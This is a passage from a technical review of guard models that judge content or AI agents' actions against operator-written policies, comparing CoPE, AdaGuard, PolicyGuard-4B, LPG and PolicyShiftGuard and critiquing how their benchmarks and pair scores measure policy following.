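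Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They then wrote two stricter and two more permissive versions of each policy. If the three strictest of the five versions forbid a certain post and the other two allow it, a model that has memorized "this kind of post is hate speech" can be right at most three times out of five unless it uses the policy.

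Chakrabarti and colleagues' conclusion that a model cannot succeed by memorizing patterns holds only for posts on which the policies disagree. If all five versions forbid an explicit call for murder, the model can learn that label from the post alone. The researchers do not report how many posts change labels between versions, which determines how much the model must rely on reading the policy during training.

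A model could also take a shortcut between memorizing and reading, by estimating how strict the policy is and how offensive the post is, then comparing the two. This would work for most of the five versions, even if the model ignored individual rules. In some areas, the developers made small edits that work against this shortcut. If an edit removes one group from a hate-speech policy's protections, an insult aimed at that group becomes allowed, while an equally offensive one aimed at another group stays forbidden. Overall strictness can't explain the difference, and the rest of the wording is unchanged, so the edit is the only clue.

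The method needs policies that give one clear answer for every post. With an ambiguous policy, the model could fall back on general ideas about what is offensive. To find ambiguities, the developers used a process they call Binocular Labeling:

1. They write a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both versions.
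3. People review only the posts on which the two sets of labels differ, and decide which label follows the policy more faithfully.
4. The developers revise the policy to settle those cases and start again, until the labels from the two versions match with an F1 above 0.9.

This saves a lot of human labeling, but nobody checks posts that GPT-4 misjudges in the same way under both versions. These errors can enter both the training and test data, and CoPE would then be scored as correct for reproducing them. The developers also left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so the training provides little evidence about rules against misinformation or scams.

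### CoPE's results by harm area

The table shows F1 in percent for the first CoPE model, CoPE-A, on posts and policy versions that Chakrabarti and colleagues kept out of training. All rows except Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, use the developers' own data. They do not report scores for fixed-category classifiers in areas outside those classifiers' categories.

| Harm area | CoPE-A | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma-9B |
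|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

ShieldGemma-9B is the most useful comparison, because Google trained it from the same base model, Gemma 2 9B. CoPE-A leads it by 4 to 21 points on the developers' policies but by only 2 on Ethos. On hate speech, CoPE-A's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 17 points on the developers' policy to 1 on Ethos. Since both fixed-category classifiers do almost as well as CoPE-A on Ethos, the dataset probably follows an ordinary definition of hate speech, which a model can apply without reading the policy closely. Chakrabarti and colleagues instead see CoPE-A's Ethos score as a sign of strong generalization to unseen policies.

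Harassment was the weakest area. GPT-4o made no false alarms there but found only 17% of the violations, which suggests that the policy forbids much that GPT-4o would not normally consider harassment. CoPE also scored low, and its developers are unsure whether the cause is inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject.

Zentropi published a larger comparison in May 2026 for the second model, CoPE-B-A4B. The test policies were new, and no post or policy text appeared in both training and test data. This time the comparison included the base model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, so it shows the effect of CoPE's training. The table again gives F1 in percent.

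| Harm area | Gemma 4 (base model) | CoPE-B-A4B | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 81 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 75 |
| Harassment | 65 | 72 | 74 | 69 | 68 |
| Hate speech | 86 | 87 | 91 | 82 | 84 |
| Self-harm | 84 | 93 | 93 | 91 | 89 |
| Sexual content | 87 | 81 | 88 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxic speech | 65 | 80 | 58 | 57 | 62 |
| Violence | 63 | 75 | 66 | 51 | 54 |
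| Average | 76 | 81 | 78 | 72 | 75 |

CoPE's training added 5 points on average, mostly from toxic speech and violence. In the other five areas the average gain was about 1 point, and CoPE-B scored lower than GPT-5.4 overall. On toxic speech, GPT-5.4 flagged every violation, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Zentropi calls its toxicity policy unique, and CoPE's developers define toxicity narrowly, as incivility toward other people in the conversation. CoPE-B may have followed this definition more closely than GPT-5.4 did. It may also have learned the definition in training, since the same people wrote the policies it was trained on.

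These results also help show how well gpt-oss-safeguard handles new policies, because another company's test policies were almost certainly new to it. OpenAI's extra training raised gpt-oss-20b's average by 3 points here, compared with 11.5 points on OpenAI's own multi-policy test, though that test's exact-match scoring can make a small improvement look large.

Small differences in the table mean little. The recall figures are consistent with a test set of about 30 violations for drugs and 39 for violence, so one post can shift recall by about 3 points. The choice of test data affects scores even more. CoPE-A scored 91 on hate speech in the original paper but 81 in the newer comparison, and its score on toxic speech fell from 90 to 77.

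Chakrabarti and colleagues do not report a version of CoPE trained on the same posts without contradictory labels, so we can't tell how much of its accuracy comes from the contradictions and how much from many clear policies and careful labels. All seven test areas also appear in training. The results therefore support the claim that a model can learn to follow a changed boundary between allowed and banned content within a familiar subject, but they don't include a test on an unfamiliar one, such as a rule about refunds.

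### Counterfactual examples and SafePO in AdaGuard

AdaGuard extends the idea of contradictory examples to AI agents. The training part of Feng and colleagues' AdaptiveSafety dataset has 10,939 examples, with policies of one to 100 rules. Some are counterfactual examples that change only the policy or only the agent's conduct. Others make changes that should not affect the verdict, such as shuffling the rules, renumbering them, or adding relevant rules that the agent did not break. A model that has learned, for example, that rule 3 is usually the broken one fails on this second kind.

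Feng and colleagues start with Qwen3Guard-Gen, the fixed-category classifier that missed nearly every violation on DynaBench. After supervised fine-tuning, they apply SafePO, their variant of GRPO, which differs from DynaGuard's variant mainly in how it rewards partly correct answers and divides the learning signal.

A reward for a right or wrong overall verdict would treat an answer that names one broken rule out of five as a complete success. SafePO compares the full list of broken rules with the correct one. A perfect answer earns 1 and a malformed one −1. An answer that lists the wrong set of rules earns

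*R* = −0.5 + *F*_set + 0.25 *F*_seq,

where *F*_set is the F1 between the two sets of rules, and *F*_seq is a similar score that also takes order into account. Suppose the agent broke rules 2 and 5. Listing only rule 2 earns 0.33, listing 2, 5 and 7 earns 0.50, and finding no violation earns −0.5. Listing the right rules in the wrong order earns 0.88. (Long answers that are not perfect lose up to 0.05.)

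SafePO also keeps a long explanation from outweighing the verdict during training. If an answer has 300 tokens of explanation and 5 of verdict, equal weights would give the verdict less than 2% of the learning signal. SafePO always gives it two thirds. A second network predicts the final reward at each token. Within the explanation and within the verdict, tokens where this prediction moves closer to the actual reward get more weight.

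The table shows accuracy before and after training. A classifier that allowed everything would score about 50% on both test sets. Feng and colleagues do not report the untrained 0.6B model's accuracy.

| Size | AdaptiveSafety, before | AdaptiveSafety, after | DynaBench, before | DynaBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | – | 82.60% | – | 51.38% |
| 4B | 59.00% | 89.30% | 51.57% | 71.82% |
| 8B | 58.90% | 89.50% | 51.93% | 76.80% |

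For the 4B model, training added 30 points on AdaptiveSafety and 20 on DynaBench, so about two thirds of the gain carried over, compared with about four fifths for the 8B model. The smallest model reached nearly 83% on AdaptiveSafety but did no better than chance on DynaBench, where it flagged 76% of the violations and 73% of the permitted conversations. A model can therefore score well on its developer's own test set even when none of that accuracy carries over. Model size mattered much more on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety.

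The supervised stage had already produced nearly all of the improvement, and SafePO added little. SafePO raised the 8B model's accuracy on DynaBench from 74.8% to 76.8% but lowered the 4B model's from 72.6% to 71.8%. Feng and colleagues caution that they evaluated the two stages with slightly different software, and they report only single runs.

### What the 17-point gap can mean

The 4B model's drop from 89.30% on AdaptiveSafety to 71.82% on DynaBench is too large to be due to chance. General-purpose models score higher on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety, so greater difficulty can't explain the drop either.

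Judging from its precision and recall, the 4B model wrongly flagged 4% of permitted items on AdaptiveSafety and 29% on DynaBench. It missed 17% of violations on AdaptiveSafety and 27% on DynaBench. Because both error rates were higher on DynaBench, the model was worse there at telling violations from permitted items, and an operator could not close the gap by making it more or less strict.

Unfamiliar rules may be one cause of the lower accuracy, but the content being classified also changes, from agents using tools to chatbot conversations. Some of DynaBench's rules also require counting or factual knowledge, and even DynaGuard-8B failed on those.

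The two datasets may also have different standards for what breaks a rule. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 42% of the permitted items on AdaptiveSafety but 9% on DynaBench. Either the policies in AdaptiveSafety are easy to misread or its labels require stronger evidence of a violation than GPT-5.2 does. AdaGuard had about 11,000 examples to learn AdaptiveSafety's standard from, but that standard would not help it on DynaBench.

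The gap therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when only the policy is new. The 89.30% isn't purely a score on familiar policies either. Feng and colleagues keep related variants of an example on the same side of the split between training and test data, but do not say whether individual rules appear on both sides. They also write that the DynaBench result "does not establish zero-shot transfer" (success on a task without any training for it).

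### Leaving out a whole website

A more controlled way to test for carry-over is to train on all domains but one and test on the one left out. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* with PolicyGuard-4B, a guard model for web agents. They also created PolicyGuardBench, a set of about 60,000 examples that each pair a policy with a record of an agent's actions on a shopping site, a shop's administration pages, Reddit, GitLab or a map service. Each policy has a single rule, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step".

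Training raised the accuracy of the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the benchmark from 69.0% to 90.1%. Llama Guard 3's accuracy was only 42.5%, and 42.4% of the pairs are violations, so its F1 of about 60% came from flagging nearly everything. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing. A short policy with only one rule was not enough to make these fixed-category classifiers useful.

Wen and colleagues then trained PolicyGuard-4B five times, each time on four of the domains.

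| Domain left out | Accuracy on the four training domains | Accuracy on the domain left out |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Map | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| Reddit | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Shopping | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| Shop administration | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Average | 93.3% | 90.8% |

The loss of 2.5 points is small compared with AdaGuard's 17, but the test data closely resembles the training data. The same agent produced all the records, in the same format of numbered clicks and inputs. GPT-4o drafted all the policies from those records, and gpt-oss-120b labeled them. Many rules about web pages are also similar across sites, so the experiment tests new websites more than new kinds of rule. For example, a rule against submitting a form with empty fields is much the same on GitLab as in an online shop.

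Wen and colleagues argue that a model relying on superficial patterns in the data would have lost much more accuracy on the missing domain. The argument is convincing for patterns specific to one domain, but the model could still be relying on patterns that all five domains share, such as GPT-4o's way of phrasing a rule that the agent has broken.

What a model learns from these rules may not carry over far. The two benchmarks on which the *UniGuard* model barely gained from PolicyGuardBench's training policies were DynaBench and ATBench, which tests agents. *UniGuard* concludes that training with policies "does not by itself solve the broader cross-format generalization problem". The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, the same as the AdaGuard model that failed on DynaBench, so a larger one might have gained more.

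Missed violations made up 90% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors on the main test. The error rate was higher when the agent took more than nine steps. Limits that depend on several actions together, such as a total budget, often caused errors. An operator with such rules is likely to see more misses than the average accuracy suggests, even on a familiar website.

### Training on one policy and changing it

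PolicyGuard-4B and AdaGuard were both trained on many policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a March 2026 study of image classifiers, tests the effect of training on only one. It also compares supervised training with reinforcement learning (GRPO with a reward for the correct verdict).

The test set, SafeEditBench, has about 60 pairs of images. An image editor made a harmless version of each harmful image by changing only the offending part, such as by replacing a weapon with a camera. Human annotators labeled all the images under five policies, L1 to L5. L1 allows every image, while L5 forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it.

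The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The table shows how each score changed from the untrained model's. Scores are F1 except on L1, where the researchers used accuracy because L1 has no violations and F1 would be meaningless.

| Training | Change on the training policy | Average change on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, L1 | +52.5 | −49.8 |
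| Reinforcement, L1 | +2.5 | −1.7 |
| Supervised, L4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Reinforcement, L4 | +4.3 | −0.3 |
| Supervised, L5 | +14.0 | −0.6 |
| Reinforcement, L5 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, supervised training on L1 produced a model that calls every image safe and scores zero on every other policy. "Safe" was the only correct answer in the L1 training data, so any supervised model would have learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning avoided this collapse because it barely changed the model, which reached only 50% on L1. The paper instead treats the collapse as a sign that supervised training overfits to one policy and that reinforcement learning reduces the problem.

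When the model was trained on L4 or L5, supervised training lowered scores on the other policies no more, on average, than reinforcement learning did. But scores on some individual policies changed a lot. After supervised training on L4, the model scored 15 points higher on L1 and 12 points lower on L5, as if it had become more permissive under every policy. On L5, flagging every image would give an F1 of 74%, and only the model with supervised training on L5 scored higher.

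None of the six versions gained as much as half a point on average on policies it hadn't trained on. At best, training on a single policy helped only on that policy, and the choice of method made little difference to how much carried over.

A second comparison favors reinforcement learning more clearly. QwenGuard-7B is an existing guard model trained with supervised learning on the LlavaGuard dataset. The researchers used the same data for reinforcement learning.

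| Model | LlavaGuard's own test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B, supervised | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

The supervised model did best on the test that resembles its training data and worst when the policies changed. It had also partly lost the ability to follow instructions. When asked how many cars were approaching in a picture, it wrote a safety assessment instead of choosing one of the answers. A model that no longer follows simple instructions is unlikely to follow a new policy. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability to follow instructions and added 21 points on UnsafeBench, another set of harmful images, where the prompt included OpenAI's content policy.

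However, even the reinforcement-trained model scored 3 points lower on SafeEditBench than the untrained one. LlavaGuard's data varies its policies only by switching or adjusting nine fixed categories, which may not be enough to teach a model to read an unusual policy. When the researchers trained instead on edited pairs of images like those in the test, the score rose to 49.4, less than a point above the untrained model. For PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues varied the policies instead of the images. They paired each training image with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it, so that the image alone could not determine the answer.

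## Tests that keep the content fixed and change the policy

Song and colleagues trained on pairs that put the same content under two policies that disagree. Such pairs also make a strict test. Suppose the game forum tests two policies, one with only the rule against cheating software and one with only the rule against account trading. One post offers an aimbot and another sells a game account, so judging each post under both policies gives four items. The table shows the verdicts of three bad classifiers. The first always flags cheating and nothing else, the second flags everything, and the third flags every post under the cheating policy and none under the trading policy.

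| Post | The policy forbids | Correct verdict | Ignores the policy | Flags everything | Ignores the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimbot offer | Cheating software | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Aimbot offer | Account trading | Allow | Flag | Flag | Allow |
| Account sale | Cheating software | Allow | Allow | Flag | Flag |
| Account sale | Account trading | Flag | Allow | Flag | Allow |
| **Items right** | | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
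| **Pairs right** | | | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each pair is one post judged under both policies, and it counts as right only if both verdicts are right. A classifier that ignores the policy gives a post the same verdict under both, so one verdict is always wrong. It therefore gets half the verdicts right but no pairs, however well it recognizes cheating.

Let *r* be the share of forbidden versions that a classifier flags, *f* the share of allowed versions that it flags, and *a* its accuracy. Call a pair reversed if the classifier flags only the allowed version. Pairs in which it flags both versions or neither add equally to *r* and *f*, so

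share of right pairs − share of reversed pairs = *r* − *f* = 2*a* − 1.

A classifier with 75% accuracy must get both verdicts right in at least half the pairs, while one with 50% accuracy may get none of the pairs right. Random guessing gets both verdicts right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. A pair score far below 25% therefore suggests that a classifier gives the same content the same verdict under both policies.

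A pair the model gets wrong is harder to interpret than one it gets right. A model that overlooks a tattoo in a photo will allow the photo whether or not the policy bans tattoos, even if it understands the ban.

The third classifier gets one pair right without using the posts. If one policy banned both cheating and trading and the other banned neither, it would get both pairs right by flagging every post under the first policy and none under the second. A good test therefore needs policies that are strict about different things, or a second kind of pair in which only the content changes, as in AdaGuard's counterfactual data.

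### Removing the rule that the content breaks

The simplest way to flip a label is to delete a rule from the policy. In *latent policy guard 40k*, a dataset for training guard models, one policy requires the chatbot to write code in C++ whatever the user asks for. If the chatbot answers in Python, nothing in the conversation itself looks wrong. The answer breaks the policy only while the C++ rule is in it.

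*LPG*, the May 2026 paper that introduced the Latent Policy Guardrail model, applies this test to three models. When the researchers first removed the whole policy, accuracy dropped by 12 to 20 points and F1 fell below 6%, because the models called nearly everything safe. This shows only that a model needs some rules before it will report a violation. In the more informative version, the researchers removed only the rules that a conversation broke, so the correct verdict became safe.

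| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdicts that changed to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

The F1 scores match the paper's results on an altered version of DynaBench, so that version is almost certainly the test set. To make it, the researchers shuffled the rules in half of the 543 examples. In 30% of the violating conversations, they also deleted the rules that the conversation broke and changed the label to safe. This lowers the share of violations from 49% to about 34%, so a classifier that labeled every conversation safe would be about 66% accurate.

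*LPG* concludes that DynaGuard-8B relies more on the content of a conversation than on the rules, and that its specialised training has "eroded" an ability that general-purpose models keep. The first claim is better supported than the second.

### Other explanations for DynaGuard's low score

A remaining rule might still forbid the conversation. DynaBench's labels mark only one broken rule per violating conversation, and its policies have 13.8 rules on average. If the gym's policy also had a general rule on members' privacy, the chatbot's reply would still violate the policy after the rule about appointment times was deleted. DynaGuard-8B would then be right to keep flagging it, but the test would count this as an error.

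Overlapping rules probably explain only a small part of the result. Qwen3-4B with reasoning changed 82% of its verdicts, so unless some of those changes were mistakes, at most 18% of the conversations it was scored on broke another rule. To explain DynaGuard-8B's result, that share would have to be more than three times as high among the conversations DynaGuard-8B was scored on.

However, the models may not have been scored on the same conversations. *LPG*'s figures imply that Qwen3-4B flagged only about 35 of the 267 violations in the original DynaBench. The 64% must therefore be a share of those 35, because a share of all 267 would mean that Qwen3-4B flagged more conversations after the broken rule was gone than before. A score from about 35 conversations has a margin of error of around 16 points. Those 35 are also likely to be the plainest violations, where the link between rule and conduct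 is easiest to see. DynaGuard-8B flags many more violations, including less obvious ones.

Long policies may be one reason Qwen3-4B finds so few violations. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that every model they tested became more lenient about a rule as the number of other rules alongside it grew. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, judged that a chatbot broke a rule on regulated advice when it encouraged a user to give a 10-year-old melatonin, but Haiku found no violation when the same rule was presented as part of OpenAI's whole Model Spec.

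A borderline "unsafe" verdict can also change to "safe" after any edit to the prompt, even an irrelevant one, and the test counts that as a success. *LPG* does not report the obvious control, which is to delete a rule that the conversation does not break and count how many verdicts change anyway.

Even with these objections, DynaGuard-8B clearly flags too many conversations after the rule they broke is deleted from the policy. In Feng and colleagues' rerun of DynaBench, it flagged 184 of 267 violations and 25 of 276 permitted conversations. If 64% of those 184 flags remained after the deletion, it would flag about 118 of the 267 conversations, or 44%, compared with 9% of ordinary permitted conversations.

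The smaller DynaGuard-4B shows the same pattern. Its scores in *LPG* imply that it found about two thirds of the violations in both versions of DynaBench. But it wrongly flagged 23% of permitted conversations in the original and about 44% in the altered version, where some of the permitted conversations were violations in the original.

A likely cause is DynaGuard's training data, in which a conversation written to break a rule normally came with that rule. Training therefore did little to teach the model to check whether the policy forbids the misbehavior it detects. The original DynaBench test pairs conversations with rules in the same way, so the model's good scores on it would not reveal this problem.

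*LPG* does not show whether training weakened DynaGuard-8B's ability to read rules, because it compares DynaGuard-8B with a different, smaller model instead of the one it started from. DynaGuard-8B also had the highest accuracy of the three models on the altered test set, at 71.8%. Training may have made it good at recognizing what violations look like without reducing its ability to read rules.

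### Shuffling the rules

A classifier should change its verdict when a relevant rule is removed from the policy, but not when the rules are reordered. Neither test is much use alone. For example, a classifier that ignores the policy would pass the reordering test.

For the second test, *LPG* uses GuardSet-X, where a single rule determines each label. The paper puts that rule in a list with other rules and runs the models with the list in its original order, reversed and shuffled.

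| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 66% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 87% |

DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy, 7.4 points, but its verdicts were the second most consistent. Most of the verdicts that changed must have gone from right to wrong, so the model seems to do better when the rules come in their original order. GuardReasoner-3B was less consistent, but its accuracy went up.

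The large standard deviations of the consistency scores, from 31 to 48 points, add no information beyond the means, although *LPG* also treats them as evidence that verdicts change arbitrarily. A quantity that is either 0 or 1 and has mean *m* always has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which gives 40 points for Qwen3-4B's 80%.

Reasoning improved Qwen3-4B's results on both tests. It raised the share of verdicts that changed when they should have from 64% to 82%, and the share that stayed the same when they should have from 80% to 89%. It also slowed the model. A verdict on GuardSet-X took an average of 9.7 seconds with reasoning and 0.25 seconds without it.

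### Reasoning without writing it out

The LPG model is an attempt to keep the benefit of reasoning and avoid the delay. It first takes ten steps in which it produces no words. At each step, a small network turns the model's internal state *h* into the next input *e*, which takes the place of a word:

*e*(*t* + 1) = Proj(*h*(*t*)).

The model uses four of the steps to work out what the user wants and six to find the relevant rules. It then writes "safe" or a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3", so it has to name a rule whenever it flags something.

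The researchers trained the model from Qwen3-4B on about 40,000 examples. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, received the correct verdict for each example and wrote the reasoning that leads to it. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

*L* = 2 *L*_out + 10 *L*_distill + *L*_ref + 0.5 *L*_explain.

*L*_out penalizes wrong verdicts. *L*_distill makes the internal states, especially the one just before the verdict, resemble those of a model that is given the full written reasoning. *L*_ref preserves the ability to reason in words, and *L*_explain requires the wordless steps to hold enough information to reconstruct a summary of the reasoning. Removing the part of *L*_distill that applies just before the verdict lowered accuracy on GuardSet-X by nearly 20 points.

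On the altered DynaBench, the model's accuracy was 68.1% with no reasoning steps, 72.2% with ten, and about 73.1% with written reasoning, which took nearly five times as long. The ten steps therefore achieved most of the gain from written reasoning, although that gain was only about 5 points.

It is less clear that the model solves the problem the deletion test exposed. For most of the training data, the researchers drew a new list of four to ten rules for each example and shuffled it, which should stop the model from relying on a rule's position. But the list for a violating conversation always included the broken rule, so the model had no examples of a conversation that is allowed under its list but would violate a different one.

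*LPG* does not report how often its model changes its verdict when the broken rule is removed. On the altered DynaBench, the LPG model judged 392 of the 543 conversations correctly, and DynaGuard-8B judged 390 correctly. The LPG model has a large lead on GuardSet-X, which it also trained on, but only a small one on PolicyGuardBench, which it had not seen. Its F1 on PolicyGuardBench is 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for DynaGuard-4B and 77.6% for GuardReasoner-8B, a fixed-category classifier.

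### PolicyShiftBench

PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues released in July 2026, uses images whose correct label depends on the policy. It covers seven risk categories, including violence, privacy and religious or cultural offense. Each policy adapts one category to one kind of service. In the cultural category, for example, a policy for Japanese hot-spring booking sites forbids visible tattoos and allows pork, and a policy for halal and kosher communities does the opposite.

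Song and colleagues labeled the images by having three AI models answer 53 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it shows a tattoo, and taking the majority answer to each question. Software then applied the policies to these answers as logical rules. For example, the halal and kosher policy blocks an image if "pork" or "alcohol" is true. Each prompt contains one policy from each of seven categories, and the image is a violation if any of those policies blocks it.

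This makes every label easy to trace, but one wrong answer can make a whole pair invalid. If the models wrongly detect a tattoo, the label changes between two policies when it should not, and a perfect classifier fails the pair. All three models agreed on 97.5% of answers, though errors may well be more common on images near a policy's boundary.

The benchmark has 2,000 items made from 265 images. Half of the items use 16 policies that also appear in the training data for PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues' own model, and the other half use 12 held-out policies. Violations make up half of each set.

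The pair score, called the Policy Shift Score, groups items that have the same image and target category. Within a group, every blocked item is paired with every allowed one. If two policies block an image and two allow it, there are four pairs. A model that gets three of the four verdicts right gets both verdicts right in only two of the four pairs, so the group scores 50%. The final score is the average over groups.

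The table gives accuracy and pair scores for models that Song and colleagues did not train. Neither half is familiar to these models, so differences between the halves mostly reflect how hard the policies and images are.

| Model | Accuracy, training policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Pair score, training policies | Pair score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 52.0% | 50.7% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
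| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 51.4% | 50.2% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 44.6% | 49.9% | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6% | 51.6% | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 55.8% | 51.0% | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2% | 58.0% | 32.1 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.8% | 54.7% | 25.4 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | 45.4 | 55.9 |

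All five guard models have an accuracy near 50% and a pair score well below the 25 expected from random guessing. They behave almost exactly like the classifier in the forum example that ignores the policy. This is expected for Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2, which are fixed-category classifiers. The result for SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B is more informative, because its developers used reinforcement learning specifically to train it to adapt to different policies.

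The general-purpose models do better, but even Gemini 3 Flash gets only about half of the flips right. Reasoning also helped here, raising Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's pair score from 25.4 to 36.2 on the training policies and from 11.8 to 23.3 on the held-out ones. But it increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

### What training on paired policies changes

Song and colleagues first trained PolicyShiftGuard with supervised training on 3,000 examples, randomizing the order and numbering of the policies so that the model couldn't rely on either. The second stage used 1,908 pairs, each made of one image with a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. Some of the pairs come from 14 additional policies that are not in the test.

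In ordinary supervised training, each half of a pair is a separate example. Song and colleagues add a loss that compares the two:

*L*_pair = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(allow)]).

Here *s*(block) is the model's score for "violation" when the policy blocks the image, *s*(allow) is the same score when the policy allows it, and *m* is the margin by which they should differ. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.6, the loss is 0.6. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score under both policies, so its loss is always the full margin. Chakrabarti and colleagues also train CoPE on contradictory labels for the same content, but the model has to learn the contrast from separate examples.

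| Model and stage | Accuracy, training policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Pair score, training policies | Pair score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 50.0% | 51.7% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3B, after stage 1 | 86.1% | 60.7% | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| 3B, after stage 2 | 86.6% | 61.1% | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| 7B, untrained | 54.5% | 50.7% | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 7B, after stage 1 | 88.3% | 67.2% | 83.1 | 57.5 |
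| 7B, after stage 2 | 86.3% | 69.9% | 73.8 | 70.4 |

For the finished 7B model, about three fifths of the gain in accuracy carried over to held-out policies, but all of the gain in pair score did. The pair score rose by 64 points on the training policies and by 70 on the held-out ones.

One reason is that the pair score covers only groups in which the label flips. Three of the seven categories (nudity, privacy and text in images) have only one held-out policy each, so an image's label can flip only between that policy and a held-out policy from another category. These three categories make up 29% of the items and count fully toward accuracy, but may contribute little to the pair score.

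One of these three policies also reverses a rule in the model's training data. All four privacy policies used in training forbid images of identity documents, but the held-out one, written for a bank's identity check, forbids every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. A model that associates identity documents with privacy violations would flag the allowed images and miss the forbidden ones. Song and colleagues' scores fit that kind of error. The 7B model found about 90% of violations under the training policies and 61% under the held-out ones, while its false alarms rose only from 17% to 21%.

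Most of the other held-out policies differ less from the training policies, because they recombine questions that the training policies already use. For example, one training policy forbids pork, beef, alcohol, tattoos, cultural taboos and offensive gestures, and the three held-out cultural policies each forbid only some of these. They test whether the model can apply a different boundary within a category it saw in training, and its pair score suggests that it often can.

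The second stage raised the 7B model's pair score by 13 points on held-out policies but lowered it by 9 on the training policies, and it barely helped the 3B model. The 7B model's average F1 rose from 72.9% after the first stage to 76.9% after the second. Song and colleagues emphasize that it is only 59.2% when the second stage omits the pair loss. Because that is below the first-stage average, the pair loss mainly prevents the damage that further training on the paired examples would otherwise do.

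Randomizing the policies in the first stage raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7 points but lowered its pair score on held-out policies from 67.2 to 57.5. The 67.2 came from plain supervised training on varied policies and is about 3 points below the final 70.4. The rounding of the published scores suggests that they come from at most 186 groups, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. The variety of policies in the training data seems to matter more than the special loss for handling flips under held-out policies.

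Training the model to explain its verdicts made it worse. After the first stage, a 7B version trained to write a short explanation before each verdict had a pair score of 41.4 on held-out policies, compared with 57.5 for a version trained on verdicts alone with the same images, policies and labels. DynaGuard did benefit from training on reasoning, at least on a safety test outside its training data. The difference may lie in the learning signal, because Song and colleagues' verdicts take up about five tokens and a three-sentence explanation can easily outweigh them.

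Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training, is 8 points more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard-7B on held-out policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the higher pair score, 70.4 to 55.9, and takes 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash. An operator whose policy resembles the training policies would probably prefer PolicyShiftGuard-7B. For an unusual policy like the bank's, Gemini 3 Flash looks safer.

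PolicyShiftGuard's result on SafeEditBench, which another team built, is the best sign that it has learned something general. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scores 61.7 there, 13 points above its untrained base model, while SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B scores slightly below the same base.

### Zentropi's steerability scores

For text, the nearest equivalent to the pair score is a benchmark from Zentropi, which develops and sells the CoPE models. It measures policy steerability, by which Zentropi means how far a model's verdicts on unchanged content follow the operator's policy rather than a built-in list of harms. The table shows steerability scores beside average F1 from Zentropi's earlier test on new policies. The steerability scores come from Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), except the one for CoPE-B-A4B, which comes from the company's launch announcement for CoPE-B-S1.

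| Model | Steerability | Average F1 on new policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | 78% |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | 75% |
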